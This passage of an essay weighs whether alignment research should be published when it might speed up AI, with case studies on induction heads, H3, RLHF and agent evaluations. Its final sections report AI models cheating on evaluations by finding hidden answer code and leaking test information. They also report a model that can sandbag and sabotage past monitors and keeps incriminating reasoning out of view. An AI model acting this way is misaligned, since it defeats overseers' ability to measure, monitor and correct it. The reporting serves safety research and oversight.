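| 5% | 0.53 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

With Greenblatt's numbers, the average safety researcher would have to advance capabilities as much as ten people working on them full-time before silence became the better policy. If silence slows safety work by only 1%, the threshold falls to a tenth of one person. So the argument depends much more on how much silence slows safety work than on the exact headcount, and nobody has measured that slowdown.

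A single large breakthrough could also reverse the result. If *T* is ten years and silence slows safety work by 50%, one publication would have to bring dangerous AI more than five years closer to do so. If silence slows safety work by only 5%, the threshold falls to six months, or about two months if dangerous AI is three years away. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad. For example, a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, might make language models much easier to interpret and also cut the computation they need about tenfold. If companies would otherwise have needed two years to find that saving, publishing it would bring dangerous AI two years closer. With *T* at ten years, that harm would outweigh the benefit if silence slows safety work by 5%, but not if it slows it by 50%.

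If a few findings do most of the harm, researchers could avoid much of it by withholding those few and publishing everything else, with little loss to safety work. Greenblatt compared publishing with not publishing at all, so his argument is strong against Leake's blanket rule but much weaker against Soares's narrower proposal.

The inequality treats all safety work as a single quantity, which can mislead if some of the work has to happen in sequence, as in Soares's toy model. If outside readers can't speed up the slowest piece, *s* is close to zero for that piece, and publishing is a loss even when *c* is small.

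Greenblatt's ratio is plausible but uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the number of technical safety researchers at 600, so the ratio requires more than 6,000 people working on capabilities, but the analysis doesn't estimate how many there are. One commenter suspected that it undercounts safety researchers by 50 to 100%, which would raise the requirement to between 9,000 and 12,000. Another inferred from separate figures that the capabilities field is growing by 30 to 40% a year, while the analysis puts growth in technical safety staff at 21%. If both growth rates are right, the ratio is rising, which strengthens Greenblatt's case.

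The assumption of equal ability is also open to doubt. Chan thinks the average alignment researcher is better at machine learning than the average capabilities researcher, though probably not better than those at the leading companies. Someone else objected that RLHF came from safety research and helped capabilities disproportionately. Greenblatt agreed that his argument would fail if safety research improved capabilities more than capabilities research did, but he doubted that RLHF was an example.

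### From not publishing to not thinking

Gao thought that fear of saying things had greatly harmed discussion of alignment, and that it did even more harm when it became fear of thinking about capabilities at all. He found it very valuable to understand how the best capabilities researchers expected to reach AGI, even where he disagreed with them. Someone who avoids the subject may end up trying to align a kind of system that nobody will build.

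According to a LessWrong post on self-censorship, when a line of reasoning comes too close to something that might help capabilities, people take a detour or, more often, drop it. The post says this habit spreads to neighbouring subjects and introduces errors there. Some members won't mention a published paper that impressed them, or say what they think AGI will require, in case they draw attention to it, even though forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on those opinions. The writer would not publish a design for AGI either, but wanted forum members to treat their silence as a serious handicap. The post adds that running an experiment without telling anyone is harmless, so people who decide not to publish can keep investigating.

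In the discussion of Leake's post, one reader who had been writing about the basics of deep learning while learning them thought this left everyone slightly better able to make decisions. Another replied that the posts did more harm than good and that the first reader should discuss the subject only in private messages. A standard that rules out introductory material would rule out almost all public discussion of AI.

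*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that a researcher who avoids everything with implications for capabilities will also avoid the most promising alignment work, because anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence must learn something about how to build a general intelligence. It also argues that personal restraint can slow AI only a little, because most people in the field won't join in.

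The post's best evidence about secrecy is a quotation from a MIRI insider. The insider said people there feared that talking to other alignment researchers would spread their way of thinking through the community to OpenAI and speed up its work. The insider came to believe that MIRI had lacked the evidence for this and should have shared more. One commenter thought MIRI had lost its leading place in the debate partly because it had published little of significance since the mid-2010s. MIRI is only one organisation, and Steven Byrnes noted that outsiders can't judge whether it was too cautious without knowing what it kept secret.

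Byrnes accepted most of the costs on the post's list but wanted people to weigh them case by case. He thinks authors should clearly withhold an idea if it would matter a lot if true and people would have to discover it anyway on the way to AGI. If it is true, someone else will eventually publish it, and he can then discuss the alignment work that depends on it. Until then, he can think about it in private. He finds case-by-case decisions stressful and doesn't expect ever to know whether he made them correctly, but he prefers them to a blanket policy.

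### Choosing what to work on

In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Neel Nanda says that what people research, and what their field admires, matters more than what they publish. He thinks that if publishing a result would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. Casper likewise thinks researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

Nanda wants a large interpretability field that values scientific understanding, and would be sad if its members gained status by making models better. He accepts that such a field will include academics who are excited about capabilities. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without also teaching anyone about interpretability. He would not worry about indirect effects, such as drawing people into the field or revealing a basic fact that someone later builds on, because he thinks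 they are too hard to trace and that worrying about them is paralysing. He is least worried about newcomers, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities.

Richard Ngo, another contributor to the post, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He suspects that people who object are mostly following a rule against doing harm rather than estimating how much harm publication would cause.

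Nanda's advice is easier to follow for a planned method than for an unexpected discovery. He admits that researchers often can't tell in advance which work will be harmful, so some will still finish a project with a result they hesitate to publish. He also thought in 2023 that interpretability had done fairly little for either capabilities or alignment, because researchers were not yet good at it. So advocates of publication and of secrecy were both relying mainly on what they expected the field to achieve later.

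*What just happened?*, a retrospective written in late 2025 or later by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, supports Nanda's emphasis but is much less hopeful. It argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing capabilities over the past decade, mostly through systems they built inside the leading companies. According to the writer, those researchers could always find an argument that their work helped safety on balance, and their colleagues were reluctant to challenge them in public. The writer no longer considers it defensible to promote alignment research as a whole, but still praises some of its results, including Anthropic's early interpretability work. The writer also wants researchers to be more open in a different way, by saying publicly what they expect their work to achieve and admitting when they were wrong.

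## Has published alignment research in fact sped up AI?

Published alignment research has contributed to more capable AI at least twice, but it is much harder to show that it brought dangerous AI meaningfully closer. Anthropic's research on "induction heads" helped inspire a new design for language models, and safety researchers developed RLHF, which companies came to use in training chatbots. By contrast, people found chain-of-thought prompting quickly without any help from alignment research. Judging each case requires considering whether safety work caused the advance, how much earlier the advance came, and what safety gained.

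A safety paper can clearly inspire an advance and still have almost no effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The effect depends on the paper's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a paper inspires a design that trains equally good models with 20% less computation. If the computation available to leading companies grows fourfold each year, the saving puts them about two months ahead. But if another team would have found the same design a year later, companies would have had it from then on anyway. An AI built five years later would then arrive no sooner because of the paper, unless the early start had lasting effects, such as more investment or further discoveries.

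### What an induction head does

An induction head is an attention head (a part of the model that lets each token use information from earlier tokens) that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next. In general, if B followed A earlier, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. This works for any A and B, including names that did not appear in the model's training data.

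This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also carries information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head searches for a position with that information, finds "sat", and raises its probability. A model with only one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

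Anthropic researchers described induction heads in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued that these heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. They studied 34 Transformers, the standard design for language models, and switched off a head in each of more than 50,000 tests. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the team changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

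Switching off induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. For large models, the team had mainly correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that removing induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters cut their accuracy on an artificial pattern task to chance. Removing them from a model with 3 billion parameters made it much less accurate, but it stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. All three models are far smaller than the leading ones.

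Olsson and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering neural networks would eventually help people be confident that the networks are safe. One worry was that in-context learning might depend on "mesa-optimisation", in which a model develops its own internal process for pursuing a goal. They found no evidence of this, and a much simpler mechanism seemed to account for most in-context learning, at least in small models. They also showed that an ability can appear abruptly during training. Safety researchers gained some understanding from these findings, but no method for making a model safer.

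### From induction heads to H3

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model (SSM) instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. In 2022, SSMs were still worse than Transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, published that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why and designed a new SSM layer called H3.

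They used two small tests. In the "induction head" test, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In "associative recall", it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier SSM designs.

| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
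|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to do both. Like attention, it turns its input into three signals, called queries (*Q*), keys (*K*) and values (*V*). It then computes

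*Q* ⊙ SSM<sub>diag</sub>(SSM<sub>shift</sub>(*K*) ⊙ *V*),

where ⊙ means multiplying the signals number by number. The shift SSM delays the keys, so that when the model reads "2", the key for "a" is still present. Multiplying the two lets "2" into the diagonal SSM, which stores it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by the query releases the stored "2".

The delay does much the same job as the first of the two heads in an induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues had tried a similar change to attention, called "smeared keys", which mixes each token's key with the previous token's key. They used it to test their theory about when induction heads form. Fu and colleagues present their delay as a change to linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and that others had published in 2020.

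Fu and colleagues compared models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text. The table shows their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The hybrids keep attention in two of their twelve layers.

| Design | Without added attention | Hybrid with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
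| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, for comparison | 20.6 | not applicable |

They then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, better than the 5.7 of GPT-Neo, an open Transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer. H3 did worse without attention. At 125 million parameters, it averaged 40.4 on a set of language tests given without worked examples, while two Transformers scored about 50.

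### How much credit does the interpretability work deserve?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It quotes Fu and colleagues, who developed H3, saying that Anthropic's paper inspired them. The quoted sentence is weak evidence, because it is about how ordinary attention can solve the recall test. But elsewhere in the H3 paper, they write that this and similar research "informed the design of H3" and their choice of tests, so Anthropic's work did help to cause the advance.

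Anthropic's work was one influence among several. It gave a reason to believe that associative recall, an old and simple test, measured something important about language models. Fu and colleagues also credit linear attention and older recurrent networks, and they cite a 2016 paper for the test. *Zoology* (2023) traces research on associative recall in neural networks back to 1969. Much of H3's training speed came from FlashConv, a faster way of running SSMs on graphics chips that is unrelated to induction heads.

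Among models without attention, H3 beat the earlier SSMs by at least three points of perplexity. But only the hybrids, which include some attention, beat the Transformer. The older Gated State Spaces hybrid already beat it by 0.8 points, and replacing its SSM layers with H3 gained only another 0.2. If hybrids are what matters, most of the improvement over the Transformer was available without H3. These figures are a rough guide, since they cover one model size and one collection of text, and the gap could be different at larger scales.

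### What came after H3

Two months after H3, several of the same researchers helped write a successor. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced attention altogether with long filters and multiplications, a scheme that includes H3 as a special case. They again used recall and induction tests, which they said came from recent work on mechanistic interpretability. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times as fast as attention. James Payor gave Hyena as his example of the harm he expected from Anthropic's circuits research.

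*Mamba* (2023) had more influence on later models. It combined H3's basic block with a standard part of the Transformer, and let the input determine what the model keeps in its running summary. The paper also checked the design with an induction-head test.

The tests also became a tool for designing models. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) drew on research into how Transformers work internally to assemble small tasks that models can be trained on in minutes, including recall with distracting tokens and compressing a sequence into one token. They trained more than 500 language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that designs which did well on the small tasks tended to do well at larger scale. Their best hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than leading designs for the same amount of computation.

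This result is arguably more worrying than H3 itself, since a way to screen designs with little compute could speed up many later projects. But a correlation among the designs one team tried doesn't show that the leading companies choose their designs this way.

### Was the forum right about these designs?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 and Hyena probably wouldn't shorten timelines much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. This assessment has held up well for designs that remove attention completely, but it now looks too dismissive of hybrids.

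Several companies have released models that mix attention with layers that need less compute. These models include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, IBM's Granite 4.0 and AI21's Jamba. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) follows Kimi Linear in using three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 model releases from 14 families, up to September 2026. They found that designs mixing different kinds of layers had become more common, but the field had not settled on one design. In a comparison of 11 of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, they found that direct lookup of earlier tokens, which attention provides, had a persistent role. The team works at Alibaba, which makes some of these models, but they decline to credit any model's quality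 to its type of attention. Companies that keep their designs secret may be using different ones.

The work on induction heads influenced these hybrids, but only indirectly. Jamba and Nemotron-H use Mamba layers, and Mamba's block is partly based on H3. Kimi Linear's layers belong to a family that combines Mamba's successor with an older rule for updating memory. Each generation needed new inventions and also drew on earlier work that didn't depend on Anthropic's. Without the induction-heads paper, hybrids would probably still exist in 2026, perhaps with slightly different layers.

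The hybrids may also have made interpretability a little harder. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the attention layers in these models do the lookup, while the linear-attention layers help determine what the model looks up. A researcher who studied only the attention layers would miss part of the process. The finding could also guide future designs, since it shows that the linear-attention layers do more than store a compressed memory.

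### The challenge to name a leading advance

A critic of Nate Soares's request had challenged others to name one major advance that depended on interpretability, and H3 doesn't fully meet that challenge. Lawrence Chan, commenting on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, said that researchers had credited interpretability for capability gains before, but as far as he knew none of those gains had contributed to the best models. His explanation was that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. When a reader asked for exceptions besides attention, he named residual connections (which carry a layer's input forward unchanged), better ways of encoding word order, and layer normalisation (which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range).

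The spread of hybrids weakens Chan's claim somewhat, because descendants of H3 did survive at larger scale. But nobody has shown that interpretability was decisive for them.

Chan also warned against taking much comfort from the record. Few ideas last, so each failure is weak evidence, while a single success could matter a great deal. If one idea in fifty makes a lasting difference, ten interpretability-inspired ideas would all fail about 82% of the time, even if interpretability were as good a source of ideas as any other. AI safety people on Twitter worried about H3 when it appeared, and Chan recalled that this helped prompt his post with Marius Hobbhahn on whether to publish. He still thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

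Another commenter thought interpretability had produced as few lasting gains in alignment as in capabilities, and that far more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. The only new alignment method this commenter could name was activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal signals. Others added a similar technique for making models more truthful, which grew partly out of research on a model trained to play the board game Othello, and a method for editing the facts a model has stored.

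The same commenter blamed exploratory research, arguing that if capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, a researcher who studies how models work in general will mostly find things that help capabilities. The commenter preferred research aimed at a model's values. A reader replied that "easier" might mean there are many ways to improve capabilities, in which case one more adds little. A workable approach to a harder problem like alignment could be worth far more, the reader argued, so the same finding might help alignment more than capabilities. The reader added that exploratory work is more likely to reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

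Recent work on training has not settled the argument. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method based on "persona vectors", directions inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. While training a model on flawed data, they added the unwanted direction to its internal signals. This supplied the trait from outside, so training did less to build it into the model. When they stopped adding the direction, the model showed less of the trait and kept most of its general ability. The method used interpretability to improve the model's behaviour, not its general ability. Better behaviour could still help companies sell their models, which is the kind of side effect that critics see in RLHF.

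### RLHF and the chatbot boom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came directly from safety researchers, and nearly every major chatbot has used it or a close variant. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would struggle to define in code. The researchers' safety concern was that an AI trained on a badly written goal may satisfy it as written and still do something its developers never wanted.

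OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 InstructGPT experiments, human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF had made the smaller model much better at doing what people asked, without giving it more knowledge than GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November, and it attracted enormous public attention and investment.

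Christiano defended research on RLHF in a January 2023 retrospective. He argued that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before trying the basic solutions, and that more ambitious methods, in which AI helps people judge AI, build on RLHF. He doubted that the research had sped up AI much, because he thought companies could at the time get nearly the same commercial result by training a model to imitate good answers. He also thought that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would have developed it anyway. He added that avoiding RLHF would have left an overhang, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up suddenly.

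Critics replied that ChatGPT had set off a race among companies and that RLHF had helped make it work. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a similar effect.

Some evidence supports him. In 2021, a team at Google trained a language model on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, without human preference ratings. Without seeing worked examples, the model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests. Companies were therefore already learning to make models follow instructions without RLHF. But OpenAI's raters preferred models trained with RLHF to models trained only on demonstrations, so a chatbot without RLHF would probably have been somewhat worse. Nobody knows whether it would have been bad enough to delay the boom.

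If ChatGPT did bring the boom forward, the main harm came from the money and attention it attracted. Their effects could have outlasted any technical lead, because companies used the money to build data centres and hire researchers. People who judge RLHF only by its technical novelty leave out this investment. But RLHF would share the blame with the size of the underlying model, the decision to offer a free chatbot, and luck.

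RLHF may also have made later advances easier. The reasoning models that companies have released since late 2024 are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This training doesn't need human ratings, but some companies already had software and staff for reinforcement learning on language models because of RLHF. That could have saved them time, although even without RLHF, the promise of the results would have given them a strong reason to build the same tools.

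Safety researchers gained a method for making today's models more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests, along with experience of how that method fails. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is useful evidence about the limits of training on approval, but researchers could have gathered it without first putting the method into a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

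### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its working before it answers. If asked for the total cost of seven £12 tickets plus a £5 fee, the model first writes that seven times 12 is 84, then adds five. This can greatly improve large models' accuracy on problems that take several steps.

Christiano says that the technique appeared several times within two months of GPT-3's release in mid-2020. Anyone with access to the model could find it by trying prompts, and players of a text adventure game built on GPT-3 were among those who did. If an alignment researcher had found it that summer and kept quiet, the first public discovery would have come weeks later at most. Safety work did not cause this advance but later benefited from it, because overseers can read what a model writes.

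The case is often useful against authors who think they alone have noticed something. It is weaker evidence about ideas that take more work to find. Thousands of people could try a new prompt, but few were reverse-engineering Transformers in 2021, so without the induction-heads paper, it might have taken much longer for someone else to find the same result.

Not everyone who could use an idea will have heard of it when it is first discovered, either. Hobbyists found chain-of-thought prompting about a year and a half before Google researchers published the best-known paper on it in January 2022, but the paper drew far more attention to the technique than the hobbyists had. Companies then took more than two years to release models trained at length to reason this way. The paper's careful tests and publicity may have sped up that work, even though the idea was already known. Someone deciding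 whether to publish a known trick would need to consider how long others would take to test it properly, as well as how long they would take to think of it.

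## Is it harmful to publish what AI models and agents can do?

Most of the senior safety people a funder surveyed in 2023 thought measuring what AI can do was worth the risk. Publishing improvements to language model agents along with the measurements is harder to defend. The agents companies had built by 2026 were also quite unlike the ones on which the defence was based.

Paul Christiano made the case for sharing such information in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). He had been asked to explain his views publicly by ARC Evals, a team at his Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent nonprofit METR. That summer, the team described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought the team should eventually share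 much more of this, including small improvements in agent design if it could not easily explain its results without them.

Christiano favoured publishing for two reasons. He thought that a better understanding of AI's abilities makes catastrophe less likely, and that faster progress on agents was roughly neutral and perhaps good. A reader pointed out that someone could doubt the claim about agents and still favour publishing test results. Christiano agreed that either reason was enough, and said that he should perhaps have put the one about understanding first.

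### Understanding and speed

Christiano mainly worried that AI would take people by surprise. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, because the harm from a theft depends on what the model can do. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and unless there is a dramatic accident, most of that evidence will come from people who test models. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

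He accepted that the same information speeds up AI development. Companies may invest more once they learn that models are better than they thought, and researchers who know where agents fail can fix the failures sooner. He expected this effect to be fairly small because the people pushing AI forward already know their models well from daily use, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. Those people were also running short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed them up less than it once had. He also doubted that many useful tricks depended on published evaluations, since people had found chain-of-thought prompting several times without them.

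His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the costs. Even if he overstated the benefits fourfold, he would still be right to favour publication. Someone who thinks governments will ignore the evidence has a larger disagreement with him, because much of the benefit would then disappear while the costs remained.

One reader wanted to consider first what people would have done anyway. That spring, somebody had told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. The reader argued that if users are about to try such a thing, it is clearly better for testers to try it first, carefully and in a controlled setting. It is much harder to justify building a more capable version than anyone else would have attempted. Another reader asked what an evaluation team should do if it stumbled on a large improvement over the best existing systems.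 Christiano's proposal covers only small improvements, so the team would need a different policy.

### The overhang calculation

An overhang is unused potential for progress that somebody could realise quickly. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano argued that if they were spending only millions on the agents built around those models, many cheap improvements would be left like "dry tinder", and companies would rush to make them all once agents became profitable. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later, so progress would be slower at that point.

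He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day now, the world would get half a day back later. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because safety researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. Let *r* be the number of days regained for each day lost, and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect, measured in present days, is

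*rv* − 1.

With his figures, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Dangerous AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the day lost now is offset by an extra half-day in the period that matters more.

Christiano was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the result across that range, with his guess for *v* in the middle column and two alternatives beside it.

| Days regained for each day lost (*r*) | Later days worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
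|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Even if later days are worth exactly twice as much, his estimates range from losing a full day to gaining most of one. He said he was ambivalent about speeding up agents but tentatively guessed that it was good. He thought later days might be worth much more than double, so elsewhere he described the same trade as probably positive. But he strongly discouraged anyone from working on agents as a way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements without help.

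Some readers thought *r* might be negative. One argued that people who work on agents now will be better at building them later, when the underlying models are stronger. If each day lost now leads to the loss of another quarter of a day later, and later days count double, the total loss is a day and a half. Christiano had heard this argument from momentum before and didn't consider the matter simple, but he thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. Another reader pointed out that the calculation holds only if people survive the next jump in capabilities, since otherwise there are no later days to regain.

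Christiano's rule for estimating *r* makes his argument weaker today. Speeding up every part of AI by one day must bring dangerous AI exactly one day closer, so *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. It will be above zero in neglected areas and below zero in heavily funded ones. Agents are no longer neglected. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they were already doing significant engineering work inside the leading companies by the spring of that year. *v* should have fallen too, because the period of powerful AI that Christiano wanted to lengthen is closer or has begun. Once *v* falls to one, no value in his range gives a gain. The calculation therefore supports publishing an improvement to agents much less in 2026 than it did in 2023.

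### Cotra's survey

Christiano believed that most safety researchers favoured sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a relevant community was mostly against it. Within weeks, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy surveyed some safety researchers. She wanted to fund researchers to build better tests of what agents can do, and used the survey as a check before acting alone. Her email said she expected the work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI. She thought this harm was smaller than the benefit of convincing people that timelines were short, if they were, and of making precautions depend on what models can do.

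Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and 30 replied. Their overall views were:

| Overall view of the funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less settled. Sixteen liked the idea at once, while 11 felt torn or found it complicated. Of the 30 people who replied, 25 rated the independence of their view at four or five out of five.

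Nate Soares of MIRI was torn and answered "no idea". He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance evaluations would miss the real problems and give false comfort. He also knew of no workable plan for responding when a test found dangerous abilities. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on capabilities, and could imagine tests helping to enforce them.

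Oliver Habryka leaned towards supporting the funding, depending on what it paid for. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million training run that taught a leading language model to act in many different games, because that would be research on making AI more capable. He thought fine-tuning runs (extra training of an existing model) costing less than about $1 million were probably good.

A commenter on Cotra's results thought that someone independent should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over AI safety funding, she picked the sample, and her email opened by saying what she wanted to launch. The replies were not anonymous, so some people were telling a possible funder what they thought of her plan. Cotra had tried to include each major school of thought, including MIRI's, and asked respondents to suggest anyone she had missed. She also disclosed that she was married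 to Christiano, and barred ARC Evals from applying for the money.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour, so the low response rate could not by itself have reversed the result. Pressure to agree with a funder is a more serious problem because nobody knows how many answers it changed. The survey is reasonable evidence that few experienced people wanted to stop such work, but weaker evidence that the work did more good than harm.

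Open Philanthropy's grants covered a narrower activity than the one Christiano defended. It offered $0.3 million to $3 million for tests of agents on realistic tasks, and would not fund projects whose main aim was to design better agents. It accepted that some grantees would improve agents a little while measuring their performance. It stopped taking applications in July 2024 to focus on other priorities.

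### The agents that companies built

Christiano defended agents based on how he expected them to work. A person gives the agent a goal, a language model proposes steps that a human would approve of, and other parts of the program carry them out. People can read each step, and the designer never has to reduce the goal to a score that the agent could cheat. Better agents would also let people get the same level of ability from weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive anyone. He wrote that agents looked likely to become as useful as humans before any serious "reward hacking", in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

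Habryka objected in the comments. He supported sharing test results, but expected companies to get better agents through end-to-end reinforcement learning, which puts a model in a complicated environment and rewards it for the final outcome. Such a model can plan internally and has a strong incentive to exploit the score. He thought this was among the least safe ways to build AI. At the time, he also knew of no good example where dividing a task among several copies of a model beat a well-written prompt. Someone gave him the example of Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that did worse when its makers removed parts of the surrounding program.

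In reply, Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make little difference to how well agents worked, probably less than RLHF had. He edited the post to clarify that he meant to defend better programs around language models, not end-to-end training of agents.

Habryka's forecast has held up better. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their reasoning models, and cheating has become bad enough to make measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

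METR was trying to find the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
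| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and its tests don't show which part of the training caused the cheating. But METR also judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, so serious cheating appeared while agents still fell short of human researchers, which is roughly the opposite of what Christiano expected.

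His claim about readable steps has held up better, though it is now in some doubt. METR concluded in its progress report that the best models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, because their designs gave them no other way to carry out a long series of steps. People could therefore probably catch bad behaviour by reading the text.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without getting caught and sometimes carry out sabotage that the company's monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages hidden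 in ordinary text. Most of the bad results come from tests where the model was instructed to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

In June, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI could see the problem. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying if training had taught it to avoid detection. Astra has fewer visible faults and is better at avoiding detection. OpenAI's results could mean that Astra really does behave better, but a reader who has only the lower count of flags can't rule out that training taught it to hide its faults.

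Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, it can probably complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes this way. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was seven minutes by 2028. Their tests were almost too easy for Astra, so they allow for anything from eight minutes to an hour. Christiano had offered to bet that the gap between what a model can do with instant answers and with written reasoning would keep growing. He may still be right, since models that write out their reasoning can finish tasks lasting many hours. But people overseeing Astra can no longer count on seeing how it did a half-hour task.

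The model's design may be part of the reason. Astra uses a "looped" Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers more than once before it produces the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

This evidence doesn't weaken Christiano's case for publishing measurements. Outsiders know about the cheating and the drop in monitorability because METR and OpenAI reported them, and a company unaware of them might trust its tests too much. The evidence does count against his other argument, that better agents are safer, because companies mostly built a different kind of agent from the one he was defending.

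### What METR publishes and who uses it

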